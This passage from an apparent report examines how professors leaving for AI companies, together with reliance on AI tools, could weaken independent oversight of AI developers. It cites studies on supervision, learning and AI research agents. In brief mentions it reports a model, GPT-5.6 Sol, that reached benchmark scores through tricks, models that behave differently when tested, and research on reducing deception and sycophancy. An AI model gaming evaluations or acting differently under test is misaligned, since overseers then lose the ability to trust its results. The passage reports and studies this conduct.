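Few of these professors were studying AI companies, so little existing oversight work stops when they leave. But universities lose people who could have checked later claims, as Michael Brenner tried to do with the Navier-Stokes proof. As companies claim more results in advanced mathematics, someone outside them has to be able to judge whether the results are right.

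Tsimerman may help make OpenAI's models safer, which would be valuable. But a safety division is part of the company whose models it studies, and the company's managers can overrule it.

Philosophers who resign tenured posts for AI companies seem to be rare. In *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)*, posted on a blog that many academic philosophers read, Leiter (2026) asked whether Levinstein was the first. Readers suggested Joshua Cohen, who went from Stanford to Apple's internal university, and Lisa Miracchi Titus, who gave up tenure at the University of Denver to work at Meta, as possible precedents. The Atlantic's article also mentions an analytic philosopher from the University of Texas at Austin who joined Anthropic. Chandar and Frazier mentioned colleagues who had left Texas and Stanford, and this philosopher and Jones may be among them.

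Several of the best-known philosophers at AI companies did not give up a professorship to join. Amanda Askell, who works on the behaviour of Anthropic's Claude models, came from OpenAI in 2021, according to Observer, and Joe Carlsmith came from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. But Shevlin held a post at Cambridge. His work at Google DeepMind covers machine consciousness, relationships between people and AI, and preparation for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do).

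Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher at the University of Sydney who once taught Shevlin, thinks the companies are hiring people who probe the issues rather than publicists. He is probably right about the individuals. But a company has a financial interest in whether its models deserve moral consideration, because protecting them could limit how it uses them. Even if its own philosophers reach the right answer, the public would have good reason to want an opinion from outside the company.

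That opinion should be easier to find in philosophy than in the economics of AI. Robert Long, who runs a non-profit that works on the wellbeing of AI systems, says that almost every philosophy doctorate leads by default to university teaching, and that there are too few jobs. If the university agrees to fill the post, a department that loses a philosopher to Anthropic can expect many applicants, unlike a department looking for an economist with Korinek's expertise.

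### Why they went, and what they may publish

Most of the published reasons for the moves come from reporters and colleagues, and only a few from the professors themselves. Tiku lists data, computing power, better pay, possible stock options and the chance to work on what the companies present as the world's most urgent problem. 张 puts computing power first. ktwu01 doubts that money or power alone explains the moves. ktwu01 suggests that AI has begun to determine how fast research goes and who can do it, so ambitious researchers want to be where that happens.

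Safety researchers have a stronger case than most for joining a company, because it can give them white-box access to its models, even before release. Those who stay at a university to remain independent may have to work on smaller models and hope that the results carry over to larger ones.

The value of this work to outsiders depends on what the company lets its staff publish. Brad Carson, a former president of the University of Tulsa, told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers in the technology industry would not let them publish. He compared their situation to an Exxon employee's when writing about climate change. Carson didn't name the companies, so nobody can check his claim. But he has little obvious reason to invent it, since he chairs a political committee that Anthropic and employees of other AI companies support.

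Tom Cunningham, an economist at OpenAI, reportedly grew frustrated with the limits on what he could publish and left for METR, the group that tested GPT-5.6 Sol. His move shows that people also leave the companies and can work on oversight without returning to a university.

Hiring may also influence academics who stay. Stephen Casper, who led the study of black-box and white-box access and is now a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, said most people on his old floor at MIT had some idea of one day working for Anthropic. He thinks the prospect can narrow the topics people study and the policies they recommend. In May 2026 Casper said publicly that he would never work for a large technology company. A friend who works in Congress had told him that lawmakers prefer experts with some tie to the industry. If that is true, researchers who stay independent can give up influence as well as salary.

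A complete break from AI companies would be hard. Casper himself would still accept their money through a third party, because federal funding for science has become uncertain.

### Whether they will come back

Gonzalez says professors on leave are supposed to learn things at a company that they could not have learned at a university, then return and teach them to their students. He expects most of his colleagues now on leave at AI companies to stay there. He says that if he had a company's resources, he would find it very hard to go back to working with graduate students who have very little equipment.

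Levinstein fits that prediction, since he joined Anthropic on leave and later resigned his professorship. But one case is weak evidence for a forecast about most people, and the other professors have had little time to decide whether to return. Stanford allows its tenured professors two years of unpaid leave in the private sector, so Jones, who joined Anthropic in mid-2026, may not have to choose until 2028.

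Stanford disputes that the absences do any harm. A spokeswoman for the business school told Business Insider that ties with industry complement its mission, according to The News International. Andrew Hall, a colleague of Jones at the school, is also away this year, and its dean, Sarah Soule, has said she worries about losing faculty to AI companies. But she thinks companies still can't match the freedom universities offer to work on a question for years without having to produce a commercial result. She is also worried about money. The university signed an agreement with Anthropic over the summer to give staff and students access to Claude, but she says it doesn't cover what AI research needs and that the costs are rising.

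Other professors take a role at a company without leaving their university. In October 2026 the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint a majority of the company's board and advises its leaders on the risks of AI. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reports that the news came less than three weeks after Harvard announced he was stepping down as senior adviser on generative AI to its largest faculty, a post in which he had helped the faculty obtain Claude and other models. Stubbs remains a professor and a member of the faculty's generative AI committee, so a count of departures would not include him, even though he now has a part in governing a company whose products his colleagues use.

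## What students lose when professors leave

A professor who keeps a university post while advising a company, as Stubbs has, can still supervise doctoral students. One who leaves usually stops, and the university loses the researchers that professor would have trained over the next 10 or 20 years. If enough supervisors leave, the supply of new independent researchers should eventually fall. The effect is hard to measure because good students choose good departments and might have done well anywhere.

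### What a supervisor teaches

Doctoral students can learn statistics from a textbook and programming from other people's code. They learn much of the rest by working beside someone who has already made mistakes in the same kind of research. This is called tacit knowledge, meaning that people can use it but can't write it all down.

Choosing a research problem takes a lot of experience. A student might propose to test whether the newest chatbot gives biased medical advice. An experienced supervisor will ask whether anyone will still be using that chatbot when the paper comes out, and may suggest studying how the bias arises instead, since the answer might also hold for the next model.

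Supervisors also teach students to distrust results that look good. Suppose a student trains a program to recognise product reviews written by AI, and it is right 98 percent of the time. The supervisor asks where the reviews came from and finds out that the human ones date from 2019 and the AI ones from 2025. The program has just learned the names of newer products. The 98 percent is an artefact, a result of how the student ran the study. Textbooks can cover artefacts in general, but nobody can list them all in advance. METR's staff needed the same suspicion when they examined how GPT-5.6 Sol had reached its scores.

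Knowing when to give up on a result is probably the hardest thing to learn alone. An effect may shrink each time the student fixes a flaw in the experiment, and no statistical rule determines when to stop and conclude that the effect was never there. A student who needs a publication has a strong incentive to carry on. A supervisor who has abandoned results of their own can tell the student when to stop. Someone who has never seen a respected scientist give up on a result may later find it harder to tell a minister that the evidence is insufficient.

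### The expulsion of German mathematicians

The clearest evidence that professors affect their students' careers comes from Nazi Germany. In April 1933 the new government passed a law that removed Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most professors. By the end of 1934 the law had driven out 41 of the country's 224 mathematics professors. Göttingen lost ten of its 17 and the University of Berlin five of its 13, while 15 of the 33 departments lost nobody.

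In *Quality matters*, the economist Waldinger (2010) used these dismissals as a natural experiment. He followed 690 people who earned doctorates in mathematics at German universities between 1923 and 1938, tracking some of them into the 1980s. He scored each professor by the citations to articles they had published in leading journals before the dismissals, and measured a department's quality by its professors' average score. He then compared the change in students' results at departments that lost good professors with the change elsewhere.

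The table shows his estimates of what a student gained from a department whose quality was higher by one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average).

| Outcome | All students | Gain from a better department |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | 13 percentage points |
| Later became a full professor | 19% | 10 percentage points |
| Had work that anyone cited | 30% | 16 percentage points |
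| Citations over a lifetime | 11 | 6.3 |

These effects are large, and they support a causal reading because the government dismissed professors for their ancestry or politics, regardless of how their students were doing. Its other policies towards universities applied to every department, so they should cancel out in the comparison. Jewish students suffered discrimination themselves, but Waldinger got the same results when he left them out. The method assumes that the two groups of departments were on similar paths before 1933, and he reports several checks that support this.

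Waldinger found that students of highly cited professors suffered most, according to Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010). He also ruled out the increase in students per professor as the whole explanation for students doing worse. The dismissed mathematicians made up 18 percent of the profession but had produced 47 percent of its work when weighted by citations. They were also younger than the colleagues who stayed. Studies of the AI brain drain similarly describe young, highly cited academics as the most likely to leave.

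*Peer Effects in Science*, a companion study of the same expulsions, found that professors' productivity depended on the quality of their co-authors but not on the quality of their department. Established scientists have networks outside their own university that most students lack. A dean who judged the damage by what the remaining professors published could therefore miss the harm to students.

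### AI professors and their students' start-ups

Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, looked for a similar effect in AI. They used LinkedIn profiles to identify 211 tenured or tenure-track AI professors who left North American universities, fully or partly, between 2004 and 2018. Of these, 149 joined companies and 62 founded their own. One left in 2004 and 40 left in 2018.

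Those 40 were about 1 percent of the AI professors in the sample, close to the yearly rate for academics aged 40 or over in the payroll records. But at the 21 universities they left, they accounted for an average of 19 percent of citations to AI professors.

Gofman and Jin then identified 504 people who graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018 and later founded AI companies. For each university and graduating year, they calculated the share of AI professors who had recently left. They controlled for lasting differences between universities, such as Stanford's closeness to investors, and for differences between years.

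When departures of tenured professors were one standard deviation higher, about 5 percent fewer graduates became AI founders. One standard deviation is roughly one extra departure in six years for a department with seven AI professors, the average number. The companies students founded raised about 20 percent less early funding, a drop of $1.66 million from an average of $8.32 million. Departures of untenured staff made no clear difference. The fall in founders was larger when deep learning professors left, when the department ranked in the top ten, and among students with master's degrees or doctorates.

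The effect on founders is modest. An average university in the study produced two AI founders every three years, so a 5 percent fall would be hard to notice on a typical campus. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020), written after a workshop, summarises an earlier draft of the study that counted 221 professors and had put the fall at 13 percent. The version that Gofman and Jin published in the Journal of Finance in 2024 still concludes that students founded fewer companies and raised less money.

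The professors did not leave at random, so the causal claim depends on ruling out other explanations. If a university had been in general decline, its graduates should also have founded fewer companies in other areas of information technology, but they did not. A weak local economy is also an unlikely cause, because 87 percent of the AI founders started their companies in a different city from their university. The best students do not appear to have avoided departments that lost professors either, since the number of new doctoral students with prestigious fellowships did not fall.

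The best evidence of what students lost is the timing of the departures. Departures four to six years before graduation, when most of the affected students had yet to enrol, had a clear effect on the number of founders, but departures one to three years before graduation did not. Gofman and Jin infer that students who overlapped with a professor had already learned something from them, while those who arrived later never had the chance.

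I find this persuasive but not conclusive. Companies that hired a professor may later have recruited more heavily from the same department, which would leave fewer graduates to start companies even if they had learned just as much. Gofman and Jin doubt that recruiters would take four years or more to use that connection. They also tried nine measures of departure, so one could look important by luck, though luck would less easily explain why the same four-to-six-year window matters for both founders and funding.

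### Founders, mathematicians and overseers

A good founder and a good overseer of an AI company both need to understand AI, but they may have little else in common. Investors reward founders for confidence, while an overseer has to be willing to say when nobody knows the answer. Some graduates who didn't start companies may have gone to work for regulators, so the 5 percent fall may include some gains for oversight. The funding result has a similar weakness because it measures investors' opinions of the founders.

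Mathematics is closer to oversight in that mathematicians spend much of their time looking for errors in arguments. But a proof contains no messy data and no model that behaves differently when someone tests it. A famous supervisor also writes letters of recommendation, and some students who became full professors may have owed that more to the letter than to the training. Waldinger notes that letters from the 1930s read much like today's. He takes this as a sign that his findings apply to modern research, but the similarity also makes it harder to separate skill from patronage.

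The German professors left more abruptly than professors who join Anthropic. Most emigrated soon after their dismissal and could hardly keep supervising students from abroad, even unofficially, whereas a computer scientist on leave in San Francisco can still read a student's draft. A department that loses one or two people this way is presumably harmed less than Göttingen was.

Some of the mathematicians expelled from Göttingen went on teaching. Richard Courant founded the institute at New York University that now bears his name, so some of the teaching Göttingen lost moved to New York. By contrast, professors who join AI companies tend to publish much less, and the people they train there are not independent of the company.

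Both studies support the claim that students lose something when good professors leave, but neither measured whether the students became worse at judging evidence. Researchers could test this directly by giving recent doctoral graduates AI evaluations with planted flaws and checking whether those who had lost a supervisor caught fewer of the flaws.

### How many departures would shrink the supply?

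An invented example shows how departures affect the number of new researchers. Suppose a country has 100 professors who supervise doctoral students in AI, and each graduates an average of 0.8 students a year, or 80 in total. Of those 80, 20 percent, or 16, take university posts. If all 16 became supervisors immediately, the number of supervisors would fall only if more than 16 a year retired or left.

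The last column of the table assumes that 9 percent of supervisors retire or leave each year.

| Graduates entering university posts | New academics in the first year | Yearly losses above which the pool shrinks | Supervisors after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 16% | 197 |
| 10% | 8 | 8% | 90 |
| 5% | 4 | 4% | 60 |

If 5 percent of graduates enter universities, the decline in supervisors reinforces itself, because fewer supervisors train fewer graduates who could replace them. After ten years the remaining 60 supervisors would produce 48 graduates a year, and only two or three of those would enter universities. If 20 percent enter, the number of supervisors nearly doubles, though in practice universities would run out of money for posts long before that.

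The 20 percent is not far from the actual share. In 2019, 24 percent of new AI PhDs in North America went into academia, down from 42 percent in 2010 (AI Index, 2021). By 2024 the share had recovered to about a third. A fall to 5 percent is possible, though far below these figures, because many first university posts are temporary. If 20 percent of graduates enter universities and only a quarter of those ever supervise doctoral students, 5 percent become supervisors. High pay in industry could also cause such a fall. *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs* (Sternlicht, 2025) reports salaries in the high six figures, and even seven, for people who have just finished a doctorate.

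Losses of 9 percent a year, however, are well above what the payroll records suggest for established academics. In 2021, 1.1 percent of those aged 40 or over left for other employers. If another 3 percent retired, a figure that is also invented, the country would lose about four supervisors in every 100, and even the 5 percent case would almost replace them. On numbers alone, it is reasonable to doubt that there is a brain drain, unless departures have risen several times over since 2021.

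But the example treats a new academic as equal to the supervisor they replace. Suppose ten supervisors leave in one year, the universities take two years to fill the posts, and the newcomers wait another year before they take on students. Together, the ten who left would have taken on eight students a year who went on to graduate, so over three years there would be 24 fewer doctorates. At 20 percent, about five of those graduates would have become academics. The number of professors would return to normal after two years, but the gap in graduates would appear only several years later, because a doctorate takes five years or more. Even then, the newcomers would have less experience than their predecessors in judging which results to trust.

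### Funding cuts and visas

Companies and funding cuts both threaten the supply of researchers. In the United States, much of the money universities need to admit doctoral students comes from federal grants. Rafael Reif, a former president of MIT, wrote in Foreign Affairs that grant freezes and cuts are forcing universities to support fewer graduate students and postdocs. Hvylya's summary of his essay, *America's brain drain accelerates as one rival quietly pulls its scientists back*, adds that Harvard announced it would halve its intake of science doctoral students for the coming academic year.

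That announcement covers the sciences in general, and Harvard may not be typical. The decline in computing has been smaller, with new doctoral enrolments falling by 15 percent in 2025. In the invented example, halving admissions everywhere would eventually cut new academics from 16 a year to eight. If the share of graduates who become academics also fell to 5 percent, there would be only two a year.

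Losing a place for a research student may harm oversight more than losing a graduate to a company. The graduate has learned to do research and might later work for a regulator, while a student whom no university can afford to admit may never get that training.

The supply is even more fragile because it depends heavily on foreign students. In 2019 they earned 64 percent of new AI doctorates in North America, and 82 percent of those graduates stayed in the United States, according to the AI Index. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, reports that visa restrictions since 2018 and talk of banning Chinese students altogether left many Chinese researchers unsure whether they could finish their studies. It also finds that a larger share of talented Chinese AI researchers now seem to stay in China from the start, though it warns that the data are limited.

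Some established researchers are also leaving the United States. AAU (2026), an association of leading research universities, lists press reports of academics from Harvard, Dartmouth and Cornell who went to an Australian university, and of dozens of researchers who will move to France. These moves leave American students without their supervisors. But they do not necessarily weaken independent oversight worldwide, since a professor in Paris can question an American company's claims about as freely as one in Boston, and will teach French students.

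### Can anything make up for the loss?

Replacing a professor can take years. After the German dismissals, most vacancies took years to fill because suitable people were scarce, appointments were slow, and the German states didn't want to pay a new professor's salary on top of the old one's pension. American universities don't have this pension problem, but leave of absence creates a milder version of it. The post isn't vacant, so a department may have to rely on temporary teachers until the professor decides whether to return.

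Gofman and Jin's results include the effect of any replacements. The universities they studied had several years to hire between a professor's departure and the graduation of the affected students, who still founded fewer companies. Replacement hiring evidently did not make up the whole loss in the 2010s. The record number of new doctorates may make junior staff easier to find now, but a new graduate can't replace a supervisor with 20 years' experience.

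Students can also learn from free software, online courses and published code. These were already available during the years Gofman and Jin studied, and professors' departures still had an effect.

Internships are a more promising substitute, because a student at a company works beside experienced people on models that no university could build. *Evolving Academia/Industry Relations in Computing Research*, a 2019 paper, notes that interns also meet students from other universities. But an intern who hopes for a job at the company no longer meets the next-job condition of independence.

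A professor's close work with a company can affect students who never leave campus. *Evolving Academia/Industry Relations in Computing Research* (2019) describes students of professors with company ties who quietly complained that they got less of the professor's time if their research was unrelated to the company. Others chose related topics to get more time with their supervisor. The paper presents this as anecdote, which is too weak a basis for policy. Still, it is worrying that people who may later oversee AI could learn to choose research problems by what gets them their supervisor's attention.

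Fellowships at non-profit organisations and government agencies avoid some of these conflicts. A fellow who spends a year testing models under a good mentor may learn to spot artefacts faster than a doctoral student. But a year is probably too short to learn when to abandon a long project. Fellowships also need mentors, most of whom will have trained at a university or a company.

Professors who come back and teach what they learned could do more than any of these to repair the damage. Gonzalez expects most of his colleagues on leave to stay away, but those who remain part-time may matter more. Of the 211 professors in Gofman and Jin's count, 70 kept a university affiliation. The study doesn't separate them from those who left completely, so its estimates can't show whether students fare better when a professor keeps some tie to the university. A supervisor's two-year leave takes up 40 percent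 of a current student's five-year doctorate, and what the professor brings back may help only later students.

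## Whether AI tools weaken or replace researchers' judgement

A university could keep all its supervisors and still produce graduates who can't judge evidence, if students leave the judging to AI. A doctoral student can now ask an AI tool to choose a statistical test, write the code, explain an odd result and draft the conclusion. Handing mental tasks to a tool is called cognitive offloading. People also do it with shopping lists and calculators, and it usually does no harm. It becomes a problem when doing the task is how a person learns something they will later need.

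Studies of AI and learning measure three effects: whether people do better work while they have the tool, whether they learn less and so do worse once it is gone, and whether they misjudge how much they have learned. A good dissertation chapter written with AI is evidence of better work, but an examiner can't tell from the chapter alone whether the student could have found its mistakes.

### School mathematics and essay writing

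A trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023 measured all three effects. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, and PNAS published the results in 2025. The pupils came from about fifty classrooms and had four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practised mathematics without AI. Others used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which had instructions meant to protect learning. Everyone then took a test without AI.

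During practice, pupils with GPT Base scored 48 percent higher than those without AI, and pupils with GPT Tutor scored 127 percent higher. In the test, the GPT Base group scored 17 percent lower than pupils who had never had AI. If pupils without AI had averaged 30 marks out of 100 both times, the GPT Base group would have averaged 44 in practice and 25 in the test. GPT Tutor largely prevented this harm, but its users did no better in the test than pupils without AI.

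Pupils in both groups misjudged the effect on their learning. The Hechinger Report, an education news site, says that those who had used ordinary ChatGPT didn't think they had learned less, and that those with the tutor thought they had done significantly better in the test. Even high-achieving pupils were too optimistic, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where some of the researchers work. The trial covered one subject at one school and can't show whether the gap would have lasted.

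In 2025, Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab used scalp electrodes to record the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. According to *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool for reflecting on one's use of AI, people who wrote with ChatGPT had the weakest connectivity across brain networks for memory, attention and planning. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. Some of these effects persisted when they wrote without ChatGPT in a final session, but only 18 people took part in it (*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, 2026).

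Weak connectivity is a poor measure of judgement, since someone who adds up a bill with a calculator would presumably also show less brain activity. Poor recall is more worrying, because people who can't remember their own argument can't defend it. The study was a preprint and had not yet passed peer review. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argued in a comment on it that some of the results should be interpreted more conservatively.

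### Programmers and computing students

Research on programmers is more relevant to oversight, because programmers have to find out why something doesn't work. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and a randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that was able to write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

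The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percent of the marks, although the paper gives the difference as 17 percent and Anthropic's summary gives the two averages as 50 and 67 percent. The gap was largest on debugging (finding and explaining errors in code), probably because the typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to fix them, while the typical AI user ran into one. The AI group wasn't significantly faster either, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

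Results within the AI group varied with how people used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had the assistant write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
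| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had the assistant repeatedly find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

These groups are very small, and participants chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked about concepts may already have been more curious or better programmers, so the table doesn't prove that asking about concepts would have raised anyone else's score.

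The study lasted about an hour and measured knowledge of one software library straight afterwards. Shen and Tamkin did the research at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, so the company had no obvious commercial reason to want this result. They also had trouble keeping people from using AI in their pilot studies. In the first pilot, 35 percent of the group that was not supposed to use AI did so anyway, and in the next, about a quarter did despite a stricter warning.

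In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested newer tools by asking 54 computing students at two American universities to program a variant of noughts and crosses. One group had an agent that edited the code directly. The other had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so those students had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students then answered questions about their own programs and added new features without the agent.

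The agent group built better programs at first but understood them much less. They were not much better at adding features, even though they started from better code. With the agent, beginners submitted programs as accurate as those of more knowledgeable students, so a teacher who marked only the programs couldn't have told which students were beginners. Students who approved the agent's changes file by file understood more than those who let it make changes automatically, but still less than the average chatbot user.

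Unlike the Turkish pupils, these students realised they understood less, but still preferred the agent. One wrote, "I didn't have to think at all." Warning students about overconfidence may therefore not be enough to change how they work. Only 11 of the 59 students originally recruited were studying for a doctorate, too few to show whether the agent would affect more advanced researchers in the same way.

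A smaller study gives some reason to doubt that AI replaces thinking altogether. Anderson (2026), in *ChatGPT: Friend or Foe When Comprehending and Changing Unfamiliar Code*, watched ten advanced student developers extend a large program, five with AI and five without. The AI users repeatedly handed parts of the work to the AI, but every problem-solving behaviour Anderson identified appeared in both groups. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a difference in how often each group showed these behaviours.

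### Why surveys are weaker evidence

In a 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues, knowledge workers said they put less mental effort into tasks when they used generative AI. Shen and Tamkin point out that surveys like this can't establish cause. People may choose AI for tasks that need little thought anyway. Spending less effort on a routine email could also leave more for harder work.

People may also be poor judges of their own effort. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) describes an experiment in which 20 developers tried to understand unfamiliar code while responding to a touch signal. Slower responses suggest greater mental effort. The developers responded 11.2 percent more slowly with AI, but rated the task about as difficult as without it. The extra effort may mean that they were checking the AI's answers, which an overseer would want. The questions about the code were too easy to show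 whether they understood it better or worse as a result.

Surveys are better at showing what practitioners worry about. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64 percent of respondents named declining skills as a challenge, and the same share named reduced understanding of the code. In interviews, 19 of 20 practitioners said they tried to understand an unfamiliar task before handing it to AI. One had built a project with unfamiliar technology and could check the project's behaviour but not its code. Similarly, an overseer with only black-box access to a model can check its outputs but not how it produces them.

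None of this proves that AI is already eroding skills across universities or whole professions. The question remains open because, according to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), experiments can measure learning but involve few people, while companies' usage records cover millions but don't show what they learned. One large study comes closer to answering it. *PAUSE* reports that a 2026 analysis of 3.2 million exchanges with a teaching program over ten years found that, after ChatGPT appeared, students spent much less time on problems AI could easily solve and did worse on later supervised questions. Since everyone got access to ChatGPT at about the same time, other changes in students' habits may explain part of the decline.

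### When AI tutors help

In other trials, students learned more with AI. KQED's *An AI tutor helped Harvard students learn more physics in less time* describes PS2 Pal, a tutor that the physics lecturer Gregory Kestin and his colleagues built for their own course. They told it to keep its answers to a few sentences, reveal only one step at a time and encourage students to try each problem. Kestin credits these practices for its success, although he has an interest in that explanation because he helped develop the tutor.

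*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a trial with 274 people in four areas of mathematics. Those who received help written by ChatGPT improved by 17 percent, compared with under 2 percent for those who got no help. Their gains were not significantly different from those of people who received help written by human tutors. The help was in the form of worked solutions, so students can evidently learn from an AI's answers, not only from hints. The comparison with no help is a weak test, because nearly any sensible explanation should do better than none.

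A good tool may also correct misplaced confidence. In *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Generated Study Tools on Learning and Metacomprehension*, a University of Maryland thesis, people who studied with interactive guides written by ChatGPT judged their own understanding more accurately than people who reread the text, though their overall test scores were no better. They had to fill in blanks in the guides, which probably showed them what they didn't know.

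Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review by a company that sells AI to schools, also concludes that general chatbots without safeguards can harm critical thinking. Students seem to learn more when the tool requires them to do some of the reasoning. This is easier to arrange in a physics course, where the tool can work from an answer key, than in research. A dissertation has no answer key, so a tool can't reliably give a doctoral student the right hint. The student can still try the problem before asking for criticism, but nothing forces them to.

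### What carries over to judging AI companies' claims

No trial described here tested whether AI use makes people worse at judging a developer's claims. The closest evidence is the debugging result, because an overseer who finds a suspicious score also has to work out what went wrong. Someone who has always asked an AI tool to explain errors has had less practice recognising tricks like those of GPT-5.6 Sol.

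Suppose a doctoral student asks an agent to redo METR's estimate for that model, and it returns the 71-hour figure. The arithmetic is correct, but a student who had discarded the doubtful attempts by hand would probably have noticed which tasks dropped out, while one who used the agent would have to think to ask about them.

AI tools probably affect researchers less than pupils. Doctoral students chose their subject and spend years on it, and a supervisor questions their results. Established researchers developed their judgement before these tools existed and can often tell when an answer looks wrong. In the study by Balepur and colleagues, students who already knew more about web programming understood their code better, whether or not they used the agent. The risk is therefore greatest for people who are still learning, especially if the supervisor who would have questioned them has left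 for a company.

Overseers should be able to work without AI, because AI tools make mistakes that look plausible and a company under examination may have built the tool. Nobody tests accountants without a spreadsheet, but a spreadsheet adds up correctly every time and has no connection to the firm under audit. Researchers could also use planted flaws to test whether training with AI weakens judgement. Half of a group of doctoral students would train with AI for a year and the other half without it, and researchers would then count how many flaws each student finds with and without the tool.

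Most of these trials also used models that are now old, though that may matter less for teaching than for research. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pooled earlier studies, found no significant difference between versions of ChatGPT, perhaps because the teaching tasks rarely needed the better one. Better models matter a great deal in research because they might supply the missing expertise themselves.

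### Agents that could do the engineering

If AI agents could do independent research, a regulator might need very few professors. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether they can in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agent couldn't look up the answers. A member of each paper's team then graded the agent's work like a conference submission.

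One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model credit, chips for experiments and full access to the web.

The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers fixed a bug in the agents' software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but didn't help with the research itself. Of the 11 collaborators asked beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, so even specialists had underestimated the agents' engineering skill. But the graders rejected both of the agents' papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

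The agents failed mainly in judgement. They began with sensible ideas, similar to those of the human researchers, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap". An overseer would make the same mistake by declaring a model safe because a few tests had found nothing.

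The agents could also ask other AI tools to review their drafts. These reviews identified many of the flaws that the human graders later found, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach, and both finished with more than half of their credit unspent.

Both papers were bad, so nobody can tell whether the AI reviewers recognised poor work or would have rejected anything. Their rejections therefore don't show that AI is more useful as a critic than as a researcher, a strength that would suit oversight. One outside reviewing tool did recommend accepting early drafts, and the agents gave this advice too much weight.

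Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures, so the problem wasn't confined to one company's model. Kirgis and colleagues' result describes what agents could do in mid-2026, and they plan to test newer models.

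### Agents that beat human proposals

AI did much better in a study that measured success with a score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to reduce ten unwanted behaviours in small AI models, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to attempts to get around safety rules. Five agents, also running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, ran each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip and checked its scores on three to five standard tests.

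Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. For example, raising a test result from 40 to 64 out of 100 would close 40 percent of the gap. They combined the scores from different tests using a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. A method that closed 64 percent of the gap on one test and 4 percent on another would score 16 percent, compared with 34 percent under an ordinary average. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

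For all ten behaviours, the agents' top-scoring method also improved the model on a test that the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the behaviours, Chen and colleagues had also collected ideas from 28 people with experience of AI safety research, who each had up to eight hours. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, and the human participants received $150 an hour.

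That comparison favours the agents because they could see their scores and try again, while the people had to submit an idea without testing it. The best AI score was also the highest of roughly 150 attempts, and the highest of many noisy measurements is usually partly luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. The agents reduced the ten behaviours but did not eliminate them, and the tests may not predict how a model behaves in ordinary use.

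The two studies used the same model, and their findings are easy to reconcile. In the study by Chen and colleagues, people had already decided what counted as success and built tests that were hard to game. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had to decide for themselves what evidence would answer the question, and did it badly. Among an overseer's tasks, current agents look most useful for recomputing results and running tests that a person has designed. They look much less reliable at deciding what to test or recognizing when the evidence is insufficient.

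That could still help universities a great deal. A small group that can't afford ten programmers may be able to afford agents at $4 an hour, and the main experiments used small models that anyone can download. But in another experiment, agents running Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and brought its safety score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released model. Only Anthropic could have run this experiment, because outsiders can't get early versions of its models.

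### Who checks the output?

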